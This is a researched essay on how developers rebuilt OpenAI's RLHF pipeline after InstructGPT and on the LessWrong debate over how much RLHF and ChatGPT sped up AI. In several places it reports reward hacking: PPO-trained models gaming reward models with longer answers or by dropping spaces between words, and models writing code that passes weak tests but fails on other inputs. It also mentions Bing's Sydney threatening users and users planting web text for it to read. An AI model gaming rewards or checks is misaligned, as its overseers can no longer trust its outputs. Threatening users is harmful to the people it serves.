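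Some OpenAI staff feared that a competitor would release a chatbot first. They could have been wrong about their rivals' plans, but Anthropic, at least, had an assistant ready. This makes it harder to argue that rivals would have waited years to release a chatbot if ChatGPT had not launched. How much time the launch saved them depends on when another company would have taken the same risk.

The two explanations are also connected, because people's enthusiasm depended on how well the product worked. Chatbots were already on the web in 2022, but BlenderBot 3 attracted no comparable audience, and Galactica's public demonstration lasted only days. ChatGPT had a stronger base model, a free and simple interface, and training that made it mostly do what people asked. Nobody tested these causes separately, for instance by offering the GPT-3.5 base model, without that training, on the same free page.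 Judging by users' experience with the original GPT-3, the base model would probably have answered many questions with more questions. Without RLHF or something that worked as well, rivals might have had no proof of demand to respond to.

OpenAI could have used RLHF to build ChatGPT without publishing the paper, since its staff already knew the method. Showing that publication mattered would require finding a company that learned the method from the paper. Microsoft had OpenAI's models and Anthropic had some of the people who invented the technique, so the paper can't have mattered much to either. Google and DeepMind also had relevant experience. Baidu is the most plausible candidate of the five, because it had large base models, no known link to OpenAI's researchers and an assistant that used both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. But Wang listed Baidu's techniques without saying when its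 engineers adopted them or which papers they worked from.

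## How other developers rebuilt the pipeline

Technical reports are better evidence of where developers learned the method than product launches are, because researchers usually cite the work they build on. Reports from 2023 and 2024 show that some developers followed the InstructGPT paper, some followed other RLHF papers, especially OpenAI's earlier ones with published code, and some trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Many combined these routes.

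### Llama 2-Chat

Meta's Llama 2-Chat is the best-documented case of a large company rebuilding the pipeline. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta turned base models of up to 70 billion parameters into chat assistants.

Meta's Llama 2 team started supervised fine-tuning with public instruction data, but found much of it too uniform or too poor for dialogue. The results improved notably when they set aside millions of those examples and used fewer, better ones from their own contractors. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations, about twice as many as OpenAI used for InstructGPT. When they checked 180 examples, the model's answers were often as good as the contractors', so they shifted more of the contractors' effort to comparing the model's answers.

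For each comparison, a Meta contractor wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and marked how much better the chosen answer was. Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons. OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT had produced at most about 1.2 million pairs, but from only 33,207 prompts. Meta had contractors compare just two answers per prompt mainly to cover more varied prompts.

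Customers' prompts had looked like the hardest part of OpenAI's data to replace. Meta instead paid people to write prompts, on a far larger scale than OpenAI had. Most universities could not have afforded this.

Meta trained its reward models with a loss that Touvron and colleagues describe as consistent with InstructGPT's, and added a term for how strongly the contractor preferred one response over the other. It trained separate models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. On held-out comparisons about helpfulness, the helpfulness model predicted the contractor's choice 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On comparisons about safety, the helpfulness model was right 62.8% of the time and the safety model 64.5%. During PPO, Meta used the safety score if the prompt had been tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.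 This rule gave priority to safety, whereas OpenAI had put helpfulness first during training.

Meta also trained its reward models on public comparison data. Its list of datasets includes those OpenAI had released from its work on summaries and WebGPT. Some of OpenAI's human feedback therefore probably helped train a competitor's model, though none of it came from InstructGPT.

Meta then used the reward models for rejection sampling and PPO. In rejection sampling, the language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers fine-tune the language model on the best one. This resembles FeedME, the method behind OpenAI's default models in early 2022, except that a reward model picks the answers instead of a labeler. Meta trained five successive versions with RLHF and used only rejection sampling until the fourth, after which it added PPO. The third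 version became worse at writing rhymes, a small example of an alignment tax. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

| | InstructGPT | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Training demonstrations | 12,725 | 27,540 |
| Source of prompts for comparisons | Mostly customers | Contractors, plus public datasets |
| Form of human judgment | Ranking of 4 to 9 outputs | Choice between 2 outputs |
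| Reward models | One, with 6 billion parameters | Two, built from chat models |
| Training against the reward | PPO | Rejection sampling, then PPO |
| PPO batch | 512 answers in minibatches of 64, used once | The same |
| Clip ratio | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| KL coefficient | 0.02 | 0.01 or 0.005, depending on model size |
| Ordinary text mixed into PPO | Yes, in PPO-ptx | Not in the published objective |

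Touvron and colleagues at Meta credit their PPO scheme to Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, but their settings are closer to InstructGPT's. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) closely reproduced the summarisation project's setup in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Their version keeps each batch of 512 whole and trains on it four times. Meta, like OpenAI for InstructGPT, split its batches into minibatches of 64 and used each one once. Meta's engineers may have taken these numbers from the InstructGPT paper, someone else's software or their own tests.

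In Meta's own evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, raters preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks. According to these raters, Meta had roughly matched ChatGPT at ordinary conversation within 16 months of the InstructGPT paper, with a strong base model and enough money.

### Open software and open data

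OpenAI had not released training code for InstructGPT. A team at Microsoft published a substitute, and *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) describes it as having "one-to-one correspondence" with InstructGPT's three stages. A user names a base model and a reward model, and one script runs all three stages. The software can also mix ordinary text into PPO training and keep a running average of the model's weights. Other open projects often left out both features, although Ouyang and colleagues had described them.

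Speed was the main obstacle Yao and colleagues set out to remove. During reinforcement learning, the model must write each answer one token at a time, which uses processors inefficiently. Writing answers took only about 20% of the computation in their setup but could take up most of the time. They sped up this step and estimated the cost of the reinforcement learning stage on rented machines:

| Model size | Processors | Time | Cost |
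|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 8 | 9 hours | $290 |
| 66 billion parameters | 8 | 2.1 days | $1,620 |
| 175 billion parameters | 64 | 20 hours | $5,120 |

These runs were smaller than OpenAI's. They covered about 132,000 answers of 256 tokens, whereas OpenAI trained each InstructGPT model on 256,000 answers of up to about 1,000 tokens. The reward model in the worked examples has only 350 million parameters. The figures show that the computing for this stage cost little by August 2023, but they don't show that $5,120 would buy a model as good as InstructGPT.

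Human feedback was still expensive, and the Open Assistant project tried to make it available to everyone. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes the procedure of demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning, and introduces an open dataset of conversations that researchers can use to train models. Meta tested Open Assistant's reward model on six sets of human comparisons. It predicted people's choices 63% of the time on average, compared with 70.6% for Meta's helpfulness model. On Meta's own helpfulness comparisons it scored 53.8%, barely better than guessing. One reason may be that those comparisons involved answers from Llama 2-Chat, which Open Assistant's reward model had not been trained on.

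### What the published descriptions left out

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) report that when they rebuilt the pipeline, plain PPO failed repeatedly even with a correct formula. The team came from Fudan University and ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. They cite InstructGPT for their main evaluation method and for mixing ordinary text into PPO, and Stiennon and colleagues for the reward model's loss.

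They began with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model adapted to Chinese and fine-tuned it on a million instruction examples. Professional annotators labeled 39,000 pairs of Chinese answers for the reward model. In plain PPO, the training loss settled and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers to be better. The model had learned fixed patterns that earned high scores, including longer answers. Response length, KL divergence and the model's certainty about its own wording were better signs of this problem than the usual curves of loss and reward.

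Zheng and colleagues then changed parts of the method one at a time:

- **KL penalty.** They found it critical for long, stable runs. Anthropic, using a much smaller coefficient of 0.001, had seen no significant effect.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** Starting PPO from a base model failed and severely damaged the model's command of language.
- **Value function.** Copying it from the reward model, as OpenAI had done, was optional, since a copy of the SFT model led to similar results. Training the value function before PPO began made the early updates steadier.
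- **Reward model training.** After 200 steps, the reward model was about as accurate as after a full pass through the data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results with it. Accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore was not a sufficient test.

They combined the choices that worked into a version they named PPO-max. Annotators preferred the English version's answers to the SFT model's 62% to 5% on prompts testing harmlessness and 44% to 30% on prompts testing helpfulness; the rest were ties. PPO lowered the Chinese model's score on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 exam questions. This was the same alignment tax OpenAI had found, and OpenAI's remedy of mixing in ordinary text reduced the loss.

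Huang and colleagues write that outsiders had struggled to reproduce InstructGPT because small choices in the software can destabilise training, answers to open-ended instructions are hard to judge, and each run takes a long time. Summaries are short and easier to check, so they rebuilt the earlier 2020 summarisation project instead and listed 25 implementation details.

Software pads short answers so that all the texts in a batch have the same length, and programmers commonly use the end-of-text marker as padding. Training then ignores the real marker along with the padding, so the model never learns to stop. The reward model also produces its score at that marker, so an unfinished answer has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such answers a fixed score of −1, which also discouraged the model from rambling.

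Huang and colleagues also disabled dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model gives slightly different probabilities to the same text each time. PPO depends on ratios of those probabilities, and the ratios should equal 1 before the first update.

They also tested reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard spread. Whitening made summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, but summaries of equal length did about equally well with or without it. They explained the purpose of many of the other details without measuring how much each contributes.

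Model size made a clear difference. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter run to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Two 1-billion-parameter runs earned high rewards but won less than 20% of comparisons. Those models had learned to leave out the spaces between words, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme".

OpenAI's released code made some of this reconstruction possible. According to Huang and colleagues, the 2020 paper misstates how the reward model's last layer is initialized, and the code has the correct version.

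### Training on OpenAI's outputs

Stanford researchers skipped most of the pipeline when they built Alpaca. They fine-tuned one of Meta's LLaMA base models on answers generated by an OpenAI model, without hiring labelers to write or rank answers. Developers who use this approach can also have a language model write the prompts, by showing it a few examples and asking for more. OpenAI had kept its demonstrations and comparisons private, but it sold access to models trained on them, so a competitor could copy the resulting behaviour.

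Some people concluded that open models would soon match ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning base models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. The answers came from public sources, including about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the resulting imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, and rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

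The results were different on factual tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of questions about facts found in Wikipedia.

| Training data | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 17 | 20 |
| Broad set of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

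ChatGPT scored 31. The broad imitations had become less accurate than their base models while sounding more like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the untrained base model also gave a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge or much time could easily miss the errors in a confident, well-organised answer.

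Imitation did transfer some of the behaviour OpenAI had paid for. The imitations produced less toxic text and refused some of the requests ChatGPT would refuse. Larger base models improved them far more than additional ChatGPT answers did. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying suits a developer that already has a strong base model and wants to avoid the cost of human feedback. A company's fine-tuning data therefore gives it little protection from rivals with equally good base models.

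### Learning from comparisons without reinforcement learning

PPO keeps up to four large models in memory: the one in training, its frozen copy, the reward model and the value function. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs only the model in training and the frozen copy. It builds on the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

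$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers. Putting that difference into the reward model's loss, with the model in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

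where $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the other. The language model now does the reward model's job, because an answer's reward depends on how much likelier the model makes it than the frozen copy does.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 4 and lowers that of the other by 6, then with $\beta$ at 0.05 the difference in rewards is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. This implies a 62% chance that a labeler would choose the preferred answer, and the loss falls to 0.47.

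DPO doesn't generate new answers during training, which avoids most of PPO's computation but means it can learn only from comparisons people have already made. PPO does generate new answers, so it can find one better than any in the dataset, or a worse one that the reward model scores too highly. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models and reward models on the same comparisons in the same order. At all three model sizes, the rewards implied by DPO predicted held-out choices less accurately than the reward models did, possibly because a reward model can change its score a great deal through its last layer, while a DPO model must shift the probabilities of many tokens.

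Developers adopted DPO anyway. Huang and colleagues list Zephyr, Mixtral and a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu among the models aligned with it. Kim and colleagues used it in 2026 for their experiments on the alignment tax.

### AI judges and checkable rewards

Developers have also used language models in place of the labelers. In AI feedback, a model receives a prompt, two answers and written criteria, and picks the better answer. Its choices can train a reward model or go straight into DPO. Anthropic's researchers described one form, constitutional AI, in 2022. An AI judge costs much less than a contractor, but it may make the same mistakes. When Gudibande and colleagues had GPT-4 rate their imitations, its ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', so style may have influenced its ratings too.

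For some tasks, reinforcement learning does not need a reward model because a program can check the answer. The program can compare a solution to a mathematics problem with the known result, or run code against tests, and give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Developers can also remove the value function, the network that estimates the expected reward, by comparing each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same problem. Suppose the model writes eight answers and three are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.375, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.375. Training then makes the correct answers more likely.

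Such a checker doesn't reward a confident tone. A model can still exploit a weak checker, for example by writing code that passes the tests but fails on other inputs. Checkable rewards also cover only part of what InstructGPT's customers wanted, because no program can verify that a story about a frog is good.

### Which stages survive

Supervised fine-tuning has changed the least of the three stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review from April 2026 (not the book of the same name), still describes the supervised model as the usual reference point for the KL penalty. The failure Zheng and colleagues saw when they skipped this stage occurred in one 7-billion-parameter model trained against a learned reward. A stronger base model with checkable rewards may need fewer demonstrations or none.

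Comparisons also remain in use, but a separate reward model is now optional. DPO merges the second and third stages into one. Developers can train a model to solve mathematics problems without comparisons and still use them to improve its conversation.

PPO's position is less certain. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* credits OpenAI with popularising PPO through InstructGPT, and in 2025 still called it the predominant method for RLHF. The 2026 review describes PPO as dominant in early large systems and an important baseline since then, and lists the amount of computation it requires among its limitations. The review's example of a modern open pipeline that uses PPO is Llama 2, which was three years old by then and had relied on rejection sampling for most of its versions.

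## How much the research and its publication sped up AI development

To say how much OpenAI sped up its rivals, one has to specify what OpenAI would otherwise have done. People who argue about RLHF often merge three alternative histories:

| Alternative history | What OpenAI would still have had | What rivals would have lacked |
|---|---|---|
| No research: OpenAI never applies RLHF to language models | GPT-3 and its successors, trained by imitation or steered with prompts | OpenAI's papers on the method, and ChatGPT in the form it took |
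| No publication: OpenAI does the research but keeps the InstructGPT paper private | The method, InstructGPT and ChatGPT | The paper's description, though not the earlier papers on summaries |
| No launch: OpenAI publishes the paper but doesn't release ChatGPT in November 2022 | The method, and models to sell to developers | Proof that tens of millions of people wanted a chatbot |

The research may have sped up AI development a great deal even if publishing it had little effect, because OpenAI could have launched ChatGPT without publishing anything.

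One of the most detailed public arguments about these effects took place on LessWrong, in the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He posted it in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. Some people in AI safety thought RLHF research had done more harm than good, because it made AI systems more useful and profitable and so brought dangerous ones closer.

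### Christiano's defence

Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet important to what companies earned from language models. He said imitation worked nearly as well, and developers could fix obvious problems with cruder techniques. OpenAI's tests give this only limited support. The largest InstructGPT model won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3 and 73.4% with the SFT baseline, which was trained only by imitation. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these win rates to score differences of 1.73 and 1.02. By that rough measure, imitation supplied about 0.7 points of the improvement and the later stages about 1.0. But labelers' preferences don't measure revenue, and a company relying only on imitation would probably have collected better demonstrations than OpenAI did.

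Christiano also expected that others would have built RLHF anyway, and that this became more certain as the method became more valuable. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. They also work alongside many others on the same systems, so each extra person adds less. He concluded that their accidental contribution to AI capabilities should be a small part of total progress, unless the details of a case show otherwise.

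Christiano next argued that avoiding RLHF would slow progress at first but speed it up later. If language models stayed awkward to use, people would underestimate what they can do and invest less. The models' underlying ability and the money to invest would still be there, a stored-up potential called an *overhang*. When someone finally made the models useful, users would discover several years' worth of ability at once, and companies would quickly raise their spending from a low level. Christiano preferred a world where training a transformative AI system costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion, since spending in the cheaper world could still grow very fast. He also thought most of the effective safety work would happen once researchers had systems close to the dangerous ones. He estimated that these effects would cancel most of the benefit of a delay.

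This argument is in some tension with his first one. If imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, then avoiding RLHF hides little ability and so creates little overhang. The arguments work better as alternatives, since either RLHF made little difference and so caused little acceleration, or it made a large difference and avoiding it would have created an overhang.

Christiano justified RLHF research by arguing that researchers need to solve simple alignment problems before they can work productively on harder ones. Several proposals for supervising more capable systems use the same ingredients as RLHF. In *debate*, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer, but developers would still have to train the systems on a limited supply of expensive human judgments.

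In the comments he conceded part of this case. Most of the follow-up work had not gone well on GPT-3 and seemed to work only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to build RLHF and worked on other approaches in the meantime. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact. The argument reduces the benefit of starting early, but not how much the early start accelerated AI.

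Christiano later added a footnote estimating his own effect. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 made him one of the 100 people who most accelerated AI, but not one of the top ten. He guessed that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The estimate covers his part in early language-model training as well as RLHF, but not the later InstructGPT work, the decision to publish it or ChatGPT, because he left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

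### The $10 billion estimate

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was "very confused" by Christiano's claim about RLHF's commercial importance. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He said ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and he estimated that it had added about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities.

RLHF was one of several differences between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT used a base model that OpenAI finished about two years after GPT-3, and Christiano pointed to significant improvements between the two. He thought three other changes mattered more than the training method. OpenAI had built ChatGPT to talk directly with the public, made it easy to try, and released it when most people didn't realise how good language models had become. He expected people to realise this no later than the release of GPT-4.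 Habryka later made the narrower claim that RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which could be true even though the base models differed.

Habryka also denied that others would have built RLHF anyway. He wrote that the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to set up its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, so rivals had even longer to build an equivalent. He overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow. That omission weakens his claim about which laboratories had pipelines more than his argument that others would not have built RLHF independently, because DeepMind had helped to develop RLHF.

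Christiano gave John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, as an example of someone likely to have done RLHF or something equally good without the earlier research. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

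The rapid spread of RLHF in 2023 can't settle the disagreement, because by then every developer could read OpenAI's papers and see ChatGPT's success. Their use of RLHF therefore doesn't show what they would have invented on their own. Böhm and colleagues' independent work on news summaries in 2019 supports Christiano on the basic idea, but it is weaker evidence of how soon another company would have spent the money to turn that idea into a general assistant.

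### Converting money into time

Christiano at first found $10 billion unreasonable. If every product, investor and management decision had an effect that large, he argued, the effects would add up to far more than the real variation in AI investment. Habryka defended the figure in steps:

1. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending at companies such as Google and Microsoft.
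2. He guessed that investment varied by about 50% from year to year, depending on market conditions and the success of products.
3. He attributed about half of that variation to products, which gave $50 billion to $125 billion.
4. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8% to 20% of the product-related variation, which seemed plausible to him for the biggest AI product in years.

A statistical correction in the exchange also favoured Habryka. When independent causes combine, their variances add up, but their standard deviations don't. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, its variance is $100^2 = 10{,}000$ in units of billions squared. A cause worth $10 billion either way contributes $10^2 = 100$, so it would take a hundred such causes to account for all the variance. A commenter made a related point that if a company needed both of its founders, each can truthfully claim its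 entire success as their counterfactual impact, and their claims add up to twice what the company achieved. Habryka's figure can therefore be right even if several other people or decisions have equally large claims.

Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he said he would probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He guessed that this could bring AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. If progress were proportional to spending, a year with 2% to 5% more investment would produce an extra one to two and a half weeks of progress. Christiano's lower figure for a single year makes sense if extra investment has diminishing returns.

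Taking everything into account, Christiano estimated that AGI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of the $10 billion would go directly into trying to build AGI, so each dollar mattered perhaps three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, and for investment attracting more investment.

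One side had called the other's figure "totally unreasonable", but their final estimates were four to eight times apart. Even that rough agreement depends on guesses, and another commenter thought Habryka's total for AI investment was much too high. The commenter considered a large technology company that spent $50 billion on AI in a year, with two dollars going to equipment for every dollar of salary. At an average salary of $300,000, it would employ about 55,000 people on AI, while the largest companies had 100,000 to 200,000 employees in all. The commenter suggested $50 billion for the major companies combined. If that were all AI investment, an extra $10 billion would be a 20% increase, and the proportional rule would give about ten weeks instead of one or two. A smaller total would also make it harder to believe that one product had added $10 billion.

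Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI also can't be used in place of Habryka's figure, because the two companies were already partners before ChatGPT and Habryka was thinking of the whole industry. Habryka expected most of the increase to come from spending inside Google and from investment in other AI companies.

The harm from speeding up AI by a week may also depend on when that week is lost. Christiano thought that bringing a public awakening to AI forward by a week was no great loss, partly because so little work on reducing AI risk was happening each week in 2018. By the same reasoning, losing a week later, when more people are working on safety, does more harm. Habryka's other large worry was the number of competitors. He expected AI to be much harder to regulate with both Google and Microsoft committed to it. Another participant replied that large companies often welcome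 rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't, and that sudden advances could make the public more willing to support regulation.

### Whether imitation would have been enough

Habryka suspected that he and Christiano disagreed mainly about whether imitation could have replaced RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Habryka thought good demonstrations would have been much harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over things like controversial statements, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano blamed those chatbots' failures mainly on weaker base models.

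As evidence, Christiano compared text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained with FeedME (imitation of top-rated answers), with text-davinci-003, which it trained with PPO. The direct comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest improvement. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for about a year noticed a dramatic improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, and a much less clear one from there to text-davinci-003. Someone else had found text-davinci-002's dialogue unimpressive in small Turing tests, then found ChatGPT clearly better on the day of its release.

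These comparisons can't isolate the effect of RLHF. The large improvement over GPT-3 reflects both new training and a new base model. The later step is closer to a fair test, but text-davinci-002 had already learned from people's ratings of model outputs, some of which may have come from models trained with RLHF. At best, the comparison shows what a reward model and PPO add to a simpler way of using human feedback. Without any RLHF research, OpenAI might not have had text-davinci-002 in that form either. One participant classed repeated imitation of top-rated outputs as a kind of reinforcement learning, though others disagreed. Under that broader definition, a modest gap between the two models is almost no evidence of how much RLHF research mattered.

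Bing's chatbot seemed to provide better evidence in February 2023. The chatbot, which Microsoft called Sydney internally, insulted and threatened some of its first users. Habryka believed, based on guesses by the writer Gwern, that Microsoft had trained it for a few months with the next best method after RLHF. He considered the result "economically unviable" and concluded that the choice of method had made the difference between a successful product and a failed one. He predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

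Bing ran on GPT-4, a stronger model than ChatGPT's. If Gwern was right about the training, a better base model had produced a worse chatbot, which would support Habryka's view. But a commenter who accepted Gwern's account thought Microsoft had also trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither of those models was trained with RLHF. Sydney also read web pages, and some users tried to plant text online for it to find. ChatGPT was not exposed to this at its launch. Habryka agreed that poor data could plausibly explain the failure but remained sceptical, and offered to bet that more imitation training alone would still leave much worse errors than ChatGPT's.

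The davinci and Sydney comparisons also measure different things. A model can improve only slightly in average quality but much more in how it behaves when people try to make it fail. One participant guessed that RLHF adds little to a model's good answers but is considerably better at preventing bad ones, and that fear of bad answers drives companies' decisions about releasing products. If so, Christiano's view about quality and Habryka's view about money could both be correct.

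The InstructGPT results don't show that RLHF prevents bad answers better than training on demonstrations alone, since the models trained only on demonstrations wrote less toxic text and invented fewer facts. But OpenAI's labelers had put helpfulness first when comparing answers, and Anthropic's models became much less harmful when labelers favored harmless answers. How well RLHF prevents bad answers therefore depends on what a developer asks labelers to prefer.

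Schulman thought in 2024 that one round of imitation would have fallen short of ChatGPT, but that several rounds of editing the model's output might have come close. His view lies between the two positions, since it counts against plain imitation as a substitute but supports Christiano's broader point that developers had alternatives to a reward model and PPO. Christiano kept to his position in his later footnote, where he still thought RLHF was "great" but that people overestimated how differently it made systems behave compared with the training that would have replaced it.

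### The case for the interface

Another participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* attributed the excitement about ChatGPT to its free, convenient chat page. This person guessed that a chatbot made with imitation and clever prompts would have impressed journalists and investors about as much. On that view, RLHF research had little to do with the AI race, because almost any competent chatbot on the same page could have started it.

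The best evidence for the interface's role in ChatGPT's popularity is that text-davinci-002 could already follow instructions, yet it had been available to developers for months without attracting a mass audience. The better text-davinci-003 is weaker evidence because it came out only days before ChatGPT, so the public had no time to discover it. Commenters also mentioned Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. It had impressed many users and seemed to rely mainly on prompts and training with role-play dialogue, although nobody in the discussion knew whether its developers had also used RLHF.

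Even if the interface caused the race, OpenAI still needed a model it was willing to release. A web page was not enough on its own, since Meta had withdrawn its demonstration of Galactica within days. A chatbot trained by imitation might have succeeded with the public, but a company afraid of embarrassment might also have refused to release it or taken it down. The interface explanation is therefore strongest on why demand appeared in November 2022 and not earlier that year, but it leaves open how good the training had to be.

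### An estimate in years

A few months later, Andrew Critch (2023) called for less vilification of OpenAI in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, arguing that its releases had helped society discuss AI risk in concrete terms. A commenter replied with a much larger estimate of the speed-up, saying that OpenAI had done more harm than good by "burning 3 to 7 years of the timeline".

The commenter compared two deliberately simplified worlds. In one, AGI arrives when computing power becomes cheap enough, whatever researchers do. OpenAI's work doesn't change the date in that world, but it gives people earlier warning and earlier systems to study. In the other, computing power doesn't matter and AGI arrives after researchers make a series of discoveries, such as the transformer (the type of neural network behind GPT-3) and RLHF, so each discovery OpenAI makes early brings AGI closer. The commenter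 thought the real world was nearer to the second.

Whether the overhang argument works also depends on which of these worlds is closer to the real one. If computing power keeps getting cheaper while developers hold back, unused potential accumulates and a later breakthrough has a more sudden effect. If progress depends on discoveries, a delay postpones later discoveries too, so less unused potential accumulates. Christiano's argument holds only if the real world is fairly close to the first, at least during the delay.

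The figure of three to seven years was a guess at how much later someone would have built something like ChatGPT if OpenAI had neither scaled up GPT-2 into GPT-3 nor invested in RLHF. The commenter had little confidence in it and asked for better estimates. It isn't directly comparable to Christiano's one to four weeks, because it includes the decision to build GPT-3, which had nothing to do with human feedback, and because it measures a delay to a chatbot. That would delay AGI by the same amount only if the pace of progress depended on discoveries alone. Another participant thought Google and others were only about six months from their own releases when ChatGPT came out. Both guesses could be right, because by late 2022 rivals had had more than two years to learn from GPT-3.

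Other replies disputed the value of the lost time. One person argued that most alignment research done before anyone understood language models would have led nowhere. If so, the important period runs from the first systems that researchers can usefully study to the arrival of AGI, and bringing both dates forward by three years would not change its length. A counterargument in the same discussion was that OpenAI can't take credit for public alarm that would have come anyway, at about the same stage of AI development. By the same reasoning, critics of RLHF can't blame OpenAI for acceleration that would have happened without it.

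In a comment that seems to date from May 2024, the LessWrong user mesaoptimizer blamed Christiano, Leike and their colleagues more than OpenAI. According to this account, they chose to work on language models because they expected RLHF to work well on such models, and this led almost inevitably to useful products, more investment and more computing power. The history only partly supports this account. Christiano did consider language models the most important place to study RLHF. But his 2017 prototype failed to impress, and OpenAI developed GPT-2 in parallel with the first RLHF project on language models. Leike was at DeepMind at the time and joined OpenAI later.

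Christiano thought the best argument that the work had done harm was that people concerned about safety had helped to train language models at all. He considered this more important than RLHF.

### What publication alone added

Most of these estimates concern a history without the research or without the launch:

| Source of the estimate | What OpenAI or its staff would not have done | Estimated effect |
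|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI a few days sooner |
| Habryka | Launch ChatGPT | About $10 billion more investment in AI |
| Christiano | Launch ChatGPT | AGI 1 to 4 weeks sooner |
| Habryka | Launch ChatGPT | AGI 8 to 16 weeks sooner |
| Commenter on Critch's post | Build GPT-3 and invest in RLHF | A chatbot like ChatGPT 3 to 7 years sooner |

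If, as Habryka claims, RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, the research sped up AI development by 4 to 8 weeks or more. None of the figures separates out the effect of the decision to publish the InstructGPT paper.

Without the paper, OpenAI could still have launched ChatGPT and revealed the demand for it. Microsoft, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies most likely to determine when more powerful systems arrived, had the least to learn from the paper because they already had either OpenAI's models or researchers with relevant experience.

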